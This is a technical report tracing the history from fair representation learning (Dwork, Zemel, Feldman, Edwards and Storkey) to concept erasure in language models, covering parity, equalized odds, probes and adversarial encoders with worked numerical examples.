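# From Fair Representation Learning to Concept Erasure in Language Models

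## Representations, protected attributes and what it means to remove one

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for changing the vectors inside a machine-learning model so that nobody can predict a chosen property, such as a person's gender, from them. It grew out of fair representation learning, in which researchers in the early 2010s tried to represent loan or job applicants as data without revealing which group they belonged to. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, where they also use it to find out what information a model relies on and to change how it behaves.

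### From an input to a vector

A model takes an input, x, which may be a row in a bank's records, a photograph or a page of text. Its first part, the encoder, turns x into a list of numbers called the representation, h. The rest of the model uses only h.

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short online biographies and used three very different encoders to predict each person's profession from the text. The simplest encoder gives h one position for every word in the vocabulary and puts a 1 there if the biography contains the word. The second averages ready-made vectors for the words in the biography. The third is a neural network that reads the biography in both directions and takes a weighted average over its words, with weights learned in training. The last step is much the same for all three encoders. The classifier multiplies the numbers in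 h by learned weights, adds them up to get a score for each profession, and picks the profession with the highest score.

The task label, y, is what the system should predict, here the profession, and ŷ is its actual prediction. The protected attribute or concept, z, is what should be hidden. In these biographies z is binary gender, which De-Arteaga and colleagues took from the pronouns, while acknowledging that two categories leave some people out. Notation varies between papers (some write A or C for z, and a few use Z for the vector left after erasure), but this report uses x, h, z and y as defined above.

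### Why deleting the gender column fails

Leaving gender out of x usually doesn't hide it, because other features contain the same information indirectly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. An observer can learn almost nothing about someone's gender from one such visit, but a browsing history has many entries, which together can reveal it.

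An invented example shows how quickly this adds up. A dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and a set of yes/no features that each hold for 60% of the women and 40% of the men. Within each gender, the features are independent of one another. Guessing gender from one feature is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 5 features is right 68% of the time, over 25 features 85%, and over 101 features about 98%. Real features overlap, so accuracy climbs more slowly. But a majority vote is just a sum with equal weights, about the simplest calculation a model can do, and a model will learn it if gender helps to predict y. Barocas and colleagues point out that if the gender column is deleted, a classifier that used it will find the redundant version and compute essentially the same function.

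De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then trained new classifiers to predict gender from what remained. The sample had equally many women and men in every profession, so guessing would have been right half the time. The classifiers were right 65.5% of the time with the word-list encoder and 68.2% with the neural network. Words like "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest remaining clues, but so many ordinary words correlated weakly with gender that deleting them all was not feasible. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes.

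So the removal has to happen in h, where the weak clues come together, and it needs a definition.

### Three meanings of "removed"

The strongest meaning of removal is statistical independence, which means that h has the same distribution in every group, so seeing h doesn't change an observer's beliefs about z. Mutual information measures how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about z, and it is zero when the two are independent. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari et al., 2026) uses an equivalent description: h and z are independent if, within a rich enough class of functions, no function of h correlates with any function of z.

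A weaker meaning is that no classifier in some stated family V predicts z from h better than a constant guess. Researchers then say that h guards z against V. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, turn this into a quantity. They take the lowest uncertainty about z that a member of V can reach without h, subtract the lowest it can reach with h, and require the difference to be smaller than some ε:

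I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h) < ε

The third meaning concerns only decisions based on h. These decisions satisfy statistical parity if every group receives positive decisions at the same rate, that is, if P(ŷ = 1 | z = a) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = b) for any two groups a and b.

Independence implies the other two. A decision made from h is some function t(h), possibly with added randomness. If h has the same distribution among women and men, then t(h) does too, so the same share of each group gets a yes. A classifier that tries to guess z from h is also a function of h, so its guesses have the same proportions in both groups, and it can do no better than always guessing the same group. Processing h cannot add information about z, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Barocas and colleagues note that this is useful in practice, because one can hand over an independent h and let the recipient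 train any model on it.

Parity does not imply independence. A lender who rejects everybody satisfies parity even if h contains the gender column. Independence is equivalent to parity for every possible yes/no rule on h.

The middle meaning is the slippery one, because it can be nearly as strong as independence or very weak, depending on V. The usual choice is the family of linear classifiers, which score each person with a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that h guards z against all of these exactly when every group has the same average h. Suppose h is a single number and there are six people:

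- Group A has the values −1, −1 and 2.
- Group B has the values 1, 1 and −2.

Both groups average zero, so h linearly guards z. A logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, will learn a weight of zero and give everyone a 50% chance of belonging to each group. But a lookup table can identify every person's group without error, because no value occurs in both groups.

A crude linear rule that guesses B whenever h is positive, and A otherwise, still gets four of the six people right. This does not contradict the theorem, because Belrose and colleagues define linear guardedness through convex losses, which penalise a prediction more and more steeply the further it is off, rather than through the number of correct guesses. For a sloped linear score, the person at 2 offsets the gain from the two people at −1. Linear guardedness also need not deliver parity. A rule that accepts everyone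 with h above zero accepts a third of group A and two thirds of group B. *LEACE* lists parity for linear classifiers as equivalent to linear guardedness, but this parity means that the average raw score is equal across groups, and acceptance rates can still differ once a cut-off is applied.

Widening V protects z only against the classifiers in the wider V. Some methods map h into a richer feature space and erase z linearly there, but Akbari and colleagues observe that this leaves z exposed to non-linear classifiers in that space. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the data-processing argument, which holds when V is expressive enough, can fail for a restricted V. A linear classifier that sorts people into several professions can sometimes reveal z through its predictions, even when no linear classifier can predict z from h directly.

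### Parity, equalized odds and the TPR gap

People also disagree about whether equal acceptance rates are the right goal. For example, suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, 40 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified, and there are two ways to choose among them.

| Rule | Group | Qualified and accepted | Unqualified and accepted | Acceptance rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
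|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | Men | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | Women | 40 of 40 | 10 of 60 | 50% | 100% | 17% |
| 2 | Men | 50 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50% | 83% | 0% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people the rule accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it accepts. Rule 1 makes no mistakes but violates statistical parity. Rule 2 satisfies parity by rejecting ten qualified men and accepting ten unqualified women.

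Hardt and colleagues see two serious flaws in parity. It forbids the perfect predictor whenever y and z are correlated, and it lets a firm choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. They proposed equalized odds, which requires ŷ to be independent of z among people with the same y. For yes/no decisions, that means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Rule 1 satisfies equalized odds, but Rule 2 does not. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

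A weakness of equalized odds is that it assumes y is accurate. Barocas and colleagues argue that if the records of who was "qualified" reflect past discrimination, equal error rates measured against those records do little good. Parity, by contrast, does not depend on y. It is also mathematically convenient, which they think partly explains its popularity.

The TPR gap measures how far a classifier is from equal opportunity. De-Arteaga and colleagues compute it for each profession as the TPR for one gender minus the TPR for the other. With names and pronouns left in, their word-list classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points for women. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly recognised, so a recruiter relying on it would see a field even more male than the real one. To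 get one figure for all professions, later papers square the gaps, average them and take the square root.

Making h independent of z guarantees parity, but the most used test of erasure, on the Bias in Bios dataset, measures an equal opportunity gap, so an eraser can do well on one criterion and poorly on the other.

### Probes, and what counts as chance

To check whether z is still in h, researchers train a probe, which is a separate classifier that predicts z from h. They freeze the model, compute h for many inputs whose z they know, train the probe on these, and test it on inputs it has not seen. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran gender classifiers on the edited biographies for the same purpose.

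A probe's accuracy should be compared with that of a constant guess, which is 50% when the two groups are the same size. Among the surgeons, always guessing "man" is right 85.4% of the time, so a probe's 85% accuracy is not evidence that h encodes gender. It is easier to make the reverse mistake and conclude from baseline accuracy that h reveals nothing about gender. Suppose that among 1,000 surgeons, 146 of them women, some feature of h picks out 200 people, 80 of whom are women. Men are still the majority both inside and outside that subset, so the best guess for everyone is "man" and accuracy stays at 85.4%. Yet the feature leaks substantial information about gender, because the probability that a person is a woman is 40% inside the subset and about 8% outside it.

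One remedy is to balance the groups, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. Another is to score the predicted probabilities rather than the guesses, using a constant prediction equal to the true group proportions as the baseline. A third is to use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the group sizes.

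Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows that z is readable from h, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may also owe part of its score to memorising its training data, so he recommends comparing it with controls such as a probe trained on random labels. A failed probe does not prove that z is absent either. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that after linear erasure, a fully fitted logistic probe scores an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction on the data used to fit the eraser. That score is not evidence about new data or non-linear probes.

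### Who removes what, from whom, and why

Much of the history depends on who removes the attribute. In the case that He and colleagues study, a hospital (the custodian) computes vectors from chest X-rays, erases a sensitive attribute z and releases the edited vectors. An honest recipient trains a diagnostic model on them, while an attacker who already knows z for some patients trains a probe to infer it for the rest. The custodian needs labels for z to fit the eraser. An employer removing gender from its own hiring model may face no attacker, only a later classifier that would pick up gender because it is useful for prediction.

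A definition of removal must also specify which models should be unable to recover z. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warned in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that people who receive a supposedly fair representation may recover z if their models are more powerful than the ones used to hide it. This risk is explicit in linear erasure methods, which are designed only to stop linear models from recovering z.

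Stronger removal also makes the representation less useful. In the hiring example, any rule based on an h that is independent of gender must accept the same share of women and men, which forces at least 20 mistakes among the 200 applicants, however good the encoder is. Rule 2 makes exactly 20. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that perfect removal can keep all other information, assuming that information is independent of z to begin with. Besides the unavoidable loss, removal also causes collateral damage, the loss of useful information that had nothing to do with z.

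How much damage is tolerable depends on what the removal is for. Belrose and colleagues name two purposes, fairness and interpretability. For interpretability, an eraser that also removes other information can mislead. If a model gets worse after someone erases part of speech, the drop is informative only if little else was removed. Simai and colleagues add a third purpose, setting a concept to a chosen value, since their method can rebuild h with a different value of z.

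## Fair representations made by a trusted party, 2012–2015

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses an online tracking network that sorted people into 66 groups by where they lived, browsed and shopped. A credit card company used these groups to decide which card to show first-time visitors to its website, so it could steer members of a minority towards worse offers without recording their race.

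"Fairness Through Awareness" (2012) splits a decision about a person between two parties. A trusted data owner, such as an online tracking network, assigns the person to a category, and a vendor, such as a credit card company, acts on that category. If the assignment is already fair, nobody has to trust the vendor or know what it is trying to achieve. The category is the representation h.

### Treating similar people similarly

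Dwork and colleagues define a fair assignment through pairs of people. A mapping M gives each person x a set of probabilities M(x) over the categories, and for every two people x and x′ it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different the two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the largest difference between their probabilities of landing in any set of categories. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of landing in the category shown the best card, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

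Giving everybody the same probabilities always satisfies the condition, but it is useless to the vendor. So Dwork and colleagues choose the mapping that satisfies the condition with the least loss to the vendor. The loss and constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. The guarantee also holds whatever the vendor does afterwards, because applying the same function to two sets of probabilities cannot move them further apart.

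The "awareness" in the title comes from d, the measure of how similar people are for the task. Dwork and colleagues argued against ignoring z because other data can reveal it and because ignoring it can lead to choosing the wrong people. Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into engineering, while the most talented students in the majority go into finance. An employer that ignores group membership and recruits finance students will get the minority's weaker candidates, even if it hires the same share of each group. A good measure d would count the minority's best engineering students as similar to the majority's best finance students, which requires knowing z.

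The same example shows why they considered statistical parity insufficient. A firm can also satisfy parity while deliberately picking unqualified minority candidates, to build a case against hiring more of them. But they saw a useful property in parity that the later work depends on. If each category is equally likely in both groups, a person's category carries no information about their group. Treating similar people similarly guarantees parity only when the groups are close under d. If they are far apart, the two goals conflict.

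The framework has two large gaps. First, somebody has to supply the measure d, and Dwork and colleagues called justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would propose a measure for public debate. Second, the linear program covers only a fixed list of people, so it contains no rule for anyone who applies later.

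### Learning the representation from data

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, turned the problem into one of machine learning. Three of the five authors, including Dwork, had worked on the earlier paper. Their encoder contains K prototypes, v₁ to v_K, which are points in the same space as the inputs and can be thought of as invented applicants. It describes a real person by how close they are to each prototype:

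h_k = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

The K numbers in h are positive and add up to 1. If there are two prototypes, at distances 1 and 2 from a person, h is (0.73, 0.27), so the person belongs 73% to the first prototype and 27% to the second. The formula also works for people who were not in the training data.

The encoder also learns the weights α in the distance d(x, v_k) = Σ_i α_i (x_i − v_ki)², a weighted sum of squared differences. It learns separate weights for each group, so grades in economics can count for more in one group than in another, as in the recruitment example. On census data with gender as z, the weights for women and men differed most on the feature "never married".

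Training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y

The constants A_z, A_x and A_y set how much each part matters. The parts are:

- **Parity:** L_z = Σ_k |mean of h_k in group 1 − mean of h_k in group 0|. It is zero when the two groups have the same average assignment to every prototype.
- **Reconstruction:** L_x = Σ_n ‖x_n − x̂_n‖², where x̂_n = Σ_k h_nk v_k is an attempt to rebuild person n from the prototypes. It keeps h informative about the person.
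- **Prediction:** L_y = −Σ_n [y_n log ŷ_n + (1 − y_n) log(1 − ŷ_n)], where ŷ_n = Σ_k h_nk w_k. Each w_k is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the prototype's own probability of a positive label.

If the two prototypes above have w = (0.9, 0.2), the person's predicted probability is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.71.

Parity and reconstruction conflict, because reconstructing x in full would also restore every proxy for z. Reconstruction also plays a part in treating similar people alike. Zemel and colleagues drop the pairwise condition from 2012 and rely instead on a smooth encoder that gives similar people similar h.

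The initial version of the method used an adversary instead of prototypes. In *Approaches to Fair Classification*, lecture slides looking back on the work, Pitassi and Zemel (2019) describe training a second model to predict z from h while training the encoder to prevent this. Alternating between the two was unstable. Using a small set of prototypes let them write the parity requirement as a simple sum, and adversaries came back only a few years later.

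### From equal averages to equal predictions

The parity term concerns h, and says nothing directly about decisions. The link between them is short. The average prediction in group 1 is

mean of ŷ = mean of Σ_k h_k w_k = Σ_k w_k · (mean of h_k)

If L_z is zero, every h_k has the same mean in both groups, so the average prediction is the same too. This holds for any weights w_k, so a vendor with a different task can learn its own weights and still give both groups the same average score.

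At the second equals sign, the average can move inside the sum only because ŷ is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Suppose everyone in group A has h = (0.5, 0.5), while half of group B has (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so L_z is zero, but a vendor who checks whether either number exceeds 0.8 can tell the groups apart perfectly. *LEACE* tied the same condition, equal group averages, to linear guardedness ten years later.

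The guarantee would be much stronger if the vendor received only one prototype per person, drawn at random with the probabilities in h. Equal averages would then make each prototype equally likely in both groups, so the draw would be independent of z and the guarantee would hold however the vendor used it. Zemel and colleagues' argument that h and z share little information is really about this draw. But when they tested whether h could serve a second task, they gave the new predictor all K numbers in h, to which only the linear argument applies.

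### The experiments

Zemel and colleagues used three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Features | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult | 45,222 | 14 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 1,157 | Any days in hospital that year | Age above 65 |

They compared their method with plain logistic regression and two earlier ways of making a classifier fairer. One changes some training labels until both groups have the same share of positives, and the other adds a penalty for discrimination to logistic regression. They measured discrimination as the difference between the groups' average prediction ŷ.

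The learned representations reduced discrimination to very low levels on all three datasets and kept accuracy fairly high. The relabelling method did well on Adult but much worse on Heritage Health. The penalty method was more reliable but still did worse overall than the learned representations. Zemel and colleagues found this surprising, because the other two methods act directly on the classifier's decisions and theirs acts only on h. However, their discrimination measure suits their method, because unless ŷ is rounded to yes or no, it measures the difference in average scores, which L_z controls, and not the difference in acceptance rates.

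They also ran an early version of the probe. They trained one linear predictor of z on h and another on the raw features without z, then compared their accuracy. On every dataset, accuracy was much closer to 0.5 with h than with the raw features. They took 0.5 as the score for random guessing, although a constant guess beats 0.5 when the groups differ in size. They acknowledged that this result was specific to one way of predicting z, so they also looked at the prototypes directly. On Adult, the largest difference between women and men in average assignment to any prototype was 0.0027, and the other datasets gave similar figures.

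That number is small enough to be useful. With ten prototypes, for example, it would limit the gap in average predictions to about 1.4 percentage points for any weights w_k between 0 and 1. This limit does not apply to a vendor who uses h non-linearly.

*iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) later re-tested the method on the same census data, with less favorable results. Tuned for predictive performance, the method matched the raw data's AUC of 0.77, but the gap between the groups' average predictions was 25 points, compared with 19 on the raw data. Tuned to treat similar people alike, it cut the gap to 1 point, but its AUC fell to 0.51, barely better than guessing. The re-test shows how much the method's results depend on the constants in its loss. It doesn't refute the 2013 results, because Lahoti and colleagues were promoting a rival method and never tuned for parity itself. They blamed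 the poor results on the attempt to reach three competing goals at once, and their own method drops group parity from the objective.

### The impartial party and the vendor

Zemel and colleagues put the penalty on the representation h because they had two parties in mind. An impartial party builds the encoder, and vendors may then do what they like with h but never see the input x. Pitassi and Zemel later described the vendor as "unknown, untrusted, un-auditable". Penalising the classifier's decisions would be simpler if the only aim were a fair classifier, but methods that penalise a classifier or change labels work only if somebody can force the vendor to use the resulting classifier.

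Zemel and colleagues claimed that such an h could turn any classification algorithm into a fair one, and they tested it once on a new task. They removed age from the Adult data, trained the encoder with gender as z and income as y, and then trained a linear predictor of age on h. Compared with a linear predictor trained on the raw features, accuracy dropped by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97%. This is encouraging, but the new task used the same people, and the derivation above already covers linear predictors.

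*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) defines the arrangement more formally, with three roles. A credit bureau might produce the data, a bank might use them, and a government authority might check the bureau's guarantees. The bureau doesn't need to see y, which is realistic if the labels are the bank's own records of past loans. The arrangement loses some performance compared with letting a trusted bank see everything, including z, and McNamara and colleagues call this loss the cost of mistrust.

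They also had a serious objection to the earlier experiments, which showed only that one particular learner had not made unfair predictions. A bank that cares only about profit has a reason to demonstrate fairness with a weak learner. The objection applies to the 2013 probe, which was linear. Any limit on what the vendor can do has to follow from h itself and hold for the strongest learner the vendor might use.

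Zemel and colleagues ended with two open problems. The first was that every definition of fairness they knew of tried to remove all differences between groups, although some outcomes, such as success at university, may really be correlated with z. Their method could be adapted to impose a quota other than equality, but they wanted something better than quotas. Equalized odds, proposed three years later, was one answer.

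The second problem was the form of h. A handful of prototypes describes a person only coarsely, and Zemel and colleagues wanted distributed representations, in which the information is spread across many numbers that vary together, as in a neural network. Adversarial methods later used such representations, and *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) kept the scenario of third parties with unknown objectives. The 2013 paper, which first appeared at ICML, won the conference's Test of Time Award in 2023 for its part in making fairness a subfield of machine learning.

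### Repairing finished data

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) starts from the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a rule can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that hired on the basis of intelligence tests and school diplomas, because these requirements shut out Black applicants and had little connection to the job. Regulators use a rough test, the 80% rule, which flags a process when the acceptance rate in one group is at most 80% of the rate in the favoured group.

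Feldman and colleagues wanted to certify a dataset without seeing the algorithm that would use it. They reasoned that if nobody can predict z from the data, no decision based on the data can have much disparate impact. They measured how well z can be predicted using the balanced error rate (BER), the average of the two groups' error rates, which is 50% for any constant guess.

The connection works because a decision rule can also be used to guess z. A rule that accepts 40% of women must accept at least 50% of men to break the 80% rule in men's favour. Guessing "man" for everyone it accepts and "woman" for everyone it rejects is then wrong for 40% of women and at most 50% of men, so the BER is at most 45%. If the best possible predictor of z has a BER above 45%, no rule that accepts 40% of women can break the 80% rule in this way. In general the threshold is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the acceptance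 rate in the disadvantaged group. This test is almost useless for very selective decisions, because at β = 4% the best predictor would need a BER above 49.5% to rule out a violation.

McNamara and colleagues later used the same reasoning to bound violations of statistical parity. For any decision made from h, the gap in acceptance rates between groups is at most 1 − 2·BER, where BER is the balanced error rate of the best possible predictor of z from h. Both results require this best possible predictor, but an auditor has only the best one they have trained.

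When a dataset fails the test, Feldman and colleagues repair it. For each numerical feature, they find a person's rank within their own group, look up the value at that rank in every group, and replace the person's value with the median of those values. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. Afterwards, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and everyone keeps their rank within their own group.

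A partial repair moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. At λ = 0.5, the woman would get 687.5 and the man 562.5. The user can choose λ to trade fairness against accuracy.

Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as 1 minus the BER for predicting y. Full repair lowered it slightly on Adult, from about 74% to 72%, but on German credit it fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than a constant guess. They also reported better accuracy than the 2013 method at any given level of fairness on both datasets, but part of that advantage came from their classifiers. Their logistic regression, which weighted the classes equally, was well ahead of the 2013 baseline before any repair.

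The repair's main technical weakness is that it treats each feature separately. Suppose two repaired features are each equally likely to be high or low in both groups, but they always match in group A and always differ in group B. Neither feature alone gives any information about z, but together they identify everyone's group. The method also handles only features with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues had to drop unordered categories from their experiments.

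The repair proposed by Feldman and colleagues was an early post-hoc edit, though it changed x rather than a model's h. It needs no encoder or retraining and ignores y. It tries to change the data as little as possible by choosing the new distribution that minimises the total distance values have to move from the original groups. Its open use of z to change people's scores creates a legal complication. When New Haven discarded a firefighter promotion test because of its disparate impact, the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination. Feldman and colleagues noted the circularity but did not resolve it.

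### The assumptions in force by 2015

| | Dwork and colleagues | Zemel and colleagues | Feldman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for z | Needed to impose parity | Needed in training and to encode each new person | Needed for every person in the data |
| Known task | Yes, d and the vendor's costs depend on it | Yes, y is in the loss, with reuse as a bonus | No |
| Downstream user | Untrusted | Untrusted | Trusted not to use z secretly |
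| Goal | Similar treatment, with parity as an option | Parity | The 80% rule, or parity after full repair |

The promise to protect people from an untrusted vendor also holds only if the people the vendor meets resemble those whose data was used to learn the representation, an assumption these papers mostly left unstated. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that no fixed representation can guarantee parity for every population, unless it is so uninformative that every rule based on it treats everyone the same.

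If a rule accepts some people and rejects others, it must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. In a population made up of people like these two, the rule accepts all of one group and none of the other. Real populations are less extreme, but a bank branch near a university may attract male applicants who are mostly students and a broad mix of women, and an encoder fitted to national data will not have equalised those two groups. A change in only the number of men and women would not affect parity, because parity compares the groups' acceptance rates.

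Lechner and colleagues accept that a designer who knows the population in advance can achieve parity. The impartial party can therefore keep its promise for one known pool of applicants, but it can't keep it for every future vendor by publishing a single encoder.

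## Adversaries and kernel penalties, 2015–2018

The 2013 prototypes described a person with a handful of numbers, and the parity term compared only the groups' averages. A deep neural network can use many more numbers, and it can easily give two groups the same average h but quite different distributions of h. Researchers who wanted deep encoders therefore needed a better measure of how much h depends on z. Two appeared at about the same time in 2015. One trains a second network to predict z from h and uses its success as the measure. The other computes a fixed statistical distance between the groups' distributions of h.

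### Four networks and one loss

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, took the first route. Their system has four neural networks:

- The encoder turns x into h.
- The decoder rebuilds x from h. Its output is x̂.
- The predictor estimates from h the probability ŷ that y = 1.
- The adversary estimates from h the probability ẑ that z = 1.

The loss has the same three-part form as in 2013, with the adversary in place of the parity term:

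L = αC + βD + γE

C is the reconstruction error and E the prediction error, as before. The new part is

D = mean of [z log ẑ + (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ)]

This is the usual log-loss with its sign reversed, so a higher value means a more successful adversary. D is 0 if the adversary is certain and right about everyone, and −0.69 if it gives everyone a probability of 50%. The adversary's weights, φ, should make D as high as possible, and the weights of the other three networks, θ, should make the whole loss as low as possible:

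min over θ, max over φ, of L(θ, φ)

Without C and E, this problem has a useless solution in which the encoder gives everyone the same h. The constant α can be 0 if nobody will reuse h for another task, and the constant γ can be 0 if there is no particular task. Only E requires y, so people whose y is unknown can still contribute to training.

Taken literally, the min-max problem requires a fully trained adversary after every small change to the encoder, which is unrealistic. Edwards and Storkey alternate instead:

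1. Take a random batch of people and compute h, x̂, ŷ, ẑ and the loss.
2. Hold the other three networks fixed and change the adversary's weights slightly in the direction that raises L.
3. Take a new batch, hold the adversary fixed and change the other three networks' weights slightly in the direction that lowers L.
4. Repeat.

They had no proof that this procedure converges, but they knew that a solution of the min-max problem is a fixed point of it. Other adversarial methods had also worked well with the procedure.

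The main difficulty is keeping the adversary at the right strength. The encoder learns from the adversary's gradient, which shows how D would change if h changed slightly. The adversary computes a score and converts it into a probability ẑ, and the gradient of D with respect to the score is z − ẑ. If the adversary gives a woman (z = 1) a 60% probability of being a woman, the gradient is 0.4. If it gives her 99.9%, the gradient is 0.001, and the encoder learns almost nothing about how to hide her gender. An adversary that is too weak produces larger gradients, but their directions have little to do with the real differences between the groups.

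The encoder can also lower D without hiding anything. If it swaps the positions of women and men in h, the current adversary misclassifies everyone, but z is as easy to predict from h as before. The adversary's next updates correct this, and the cycle can repeat. Edwards and Storkey tried monitoring the adversary's accuracy, pausing the adversary's updates when it rose above a threshold such as 90% and the encoder's updates when it fell below one such as 60%. This sometimes helped, but they still listed unstable training as an open problem.

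### From a failed adversary to a bound on discrimination

What does a weak adversary imply about a vendor's decisions? The link is the H-divergence, a measure of how well a set of classifiers can tell two groups apart. Let H be a set of yes/no rules η that act on h, and suppose that for every rule H also contains its reverse. Then

d_H = 2 · max over η in H of |P(η(h) = 1 | z = 0) − P(η(h) = 1 | z = 1)|

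Discrimination, as Edwards and Storkey measure it, is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. For a vendor's classifier, that is the quantity between the bars, with the vendor's rule as η. If the vendor's rule belongs to H, it can't exceed the maximum over H, so

discrimination ≤ ½ d_H

The right-hand side can also be written in terms of prediction error, because the rule in H that separates the groups best is also the best predictor of z in H. If BER is that predictor's balanced error rate, ½ d_H equals 1 − 2·BER. McNamara and colleagues gave the same bound for the best possible predictor of z, whereas here the predictor must come from H. If the best adversary in H has a BER of 45%, no vendor using a rule from H can produce a gap above 10 percentage points.

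The restriction to H matters because a vendor that uses a larger network or a different kind of model may not satisfy it. Edwards and Storkey's own predictor satisfied it comfortably, since it was a logistic regression and their adversary had one to three hidden layers.

A second problem is that the bound requires the best adversary in H, which training may not find. The trained adversary's success gives only a lower limit on d_H, but the bound requires an upper limit. If the adversary performs at chance level, h may contain no trace of z, or the adversary may have trained badly. Experiments on text soon produced clear cases of bad training.

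Even a perfect adversary would establish the bound only for the people in the sample. For new people, the theory adds a term that grows with the complexity of H. Suppose a linear adversary that reads 100 numbers fails completely on a sample of 10,000 people per group. With the constants in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), the bound still allows a gap of 46 points at 95% confidence. Real gaps should be much smaller than this worst case, but the bound is more useful as a reason to train against an adversary than as a guarantee about the result.

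### Income, hospital readmission and text on faces

Edwards and Storkey compared their method with the 2013 prototypes on two datasets, Adult and Diabetes. For Adult, y and z were again income and gender. Diabetes contains records of about 100,000 American hospital patients. For this dataset, y was readmission and z was race, reduced to Caucasian or not.

For each method they tried 100 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the loss weights and the number of layers or prototypes. They then chose the model with the highest value of

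accuracy − t · discrimination

on validation data, and measured the same quantity on test data. At t = 1, the value used in 2013, a point of discrimination costs as much as a point of accuracy. They varied t from 0 to 3 and repeated everything on five random splits of the data.

The adversarial method had the better average at every t on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult and for values up to about 2 on Diabetes. The prototype method was sensitive to its starting point and often got stuck during training, though it gave good results if run enough times. On Adult, discrimination fell roughly linearly as Edwards and Storkey shifted weight from prediction to the adversary, until more weight made little difference.

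This is decent evidence that deep encoders gave a better trade-off between accuracy and parity. It is weaker evidence that they removed information about z from h, because the comparison scored only decisions. Edwards and Storkey did not report how well a newly trained attacker could predict z from the final h, which a data owner with an untrusted vendor would want to know.

Their other experiment was about privacy. They wanted to remove things like licence plates from photographs, or doctors' annotations from X-rays, while changing the rest of the image as little as possible. They took 10,168 photographs of faces, shrank them to 100 × 80 grey pixels and printed text at a random place on half of the training images. The variable z records whether an image contains text, and there is no y. The output of interest is the rebuilt image x̂, so the adversary takes x̂ as its input instead of a hidden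 vector.

The system handled each image in patches of 5 × 5 pixels. A small classifier estimated the probability that a patch contained text. If the probability was above 0.7, an autoencoder redrew the patch. Otherwise, the system copied it unchanged. The adversary then evaluated the whole image.

The system was trained on one set of images labelled as containing text and another labelled as clean, with no face appearing in both. Such data is much easier to collect than matched pairs, though Edwards and Storkey did use matched pairs of 200 photographs to choose the settings. The results on 49 test photographs looked plausible, but flaws were visible on zooming in. Prototypes would have struggled with this task, because they would have had to rebuild every face as a weighted average of a few templates. The task also resembles later concept erasure more than the fairness experiments do, since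 the aim was to remove the text and leave everything else unchanged. Edwards and Storkey left for future work the harder case of gender, which is spread over the whole face rather than confined to a few patches like a printed name.

### Earlier adversaries

The earliest adversarial method that Edwards and Storkey knew of was predictability minimization, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in a 1991 technical report. The journal version, *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (1992), describes a network that turns an input into a code of several units, each with a value between 0 and 1. Schmidhuber wanted the units to be statistically independent, so that none repeated information found in the others. For each unit, he trained a predictor to estimate its value from the remaining units, and trained the units to maximize the predictors' squared error.

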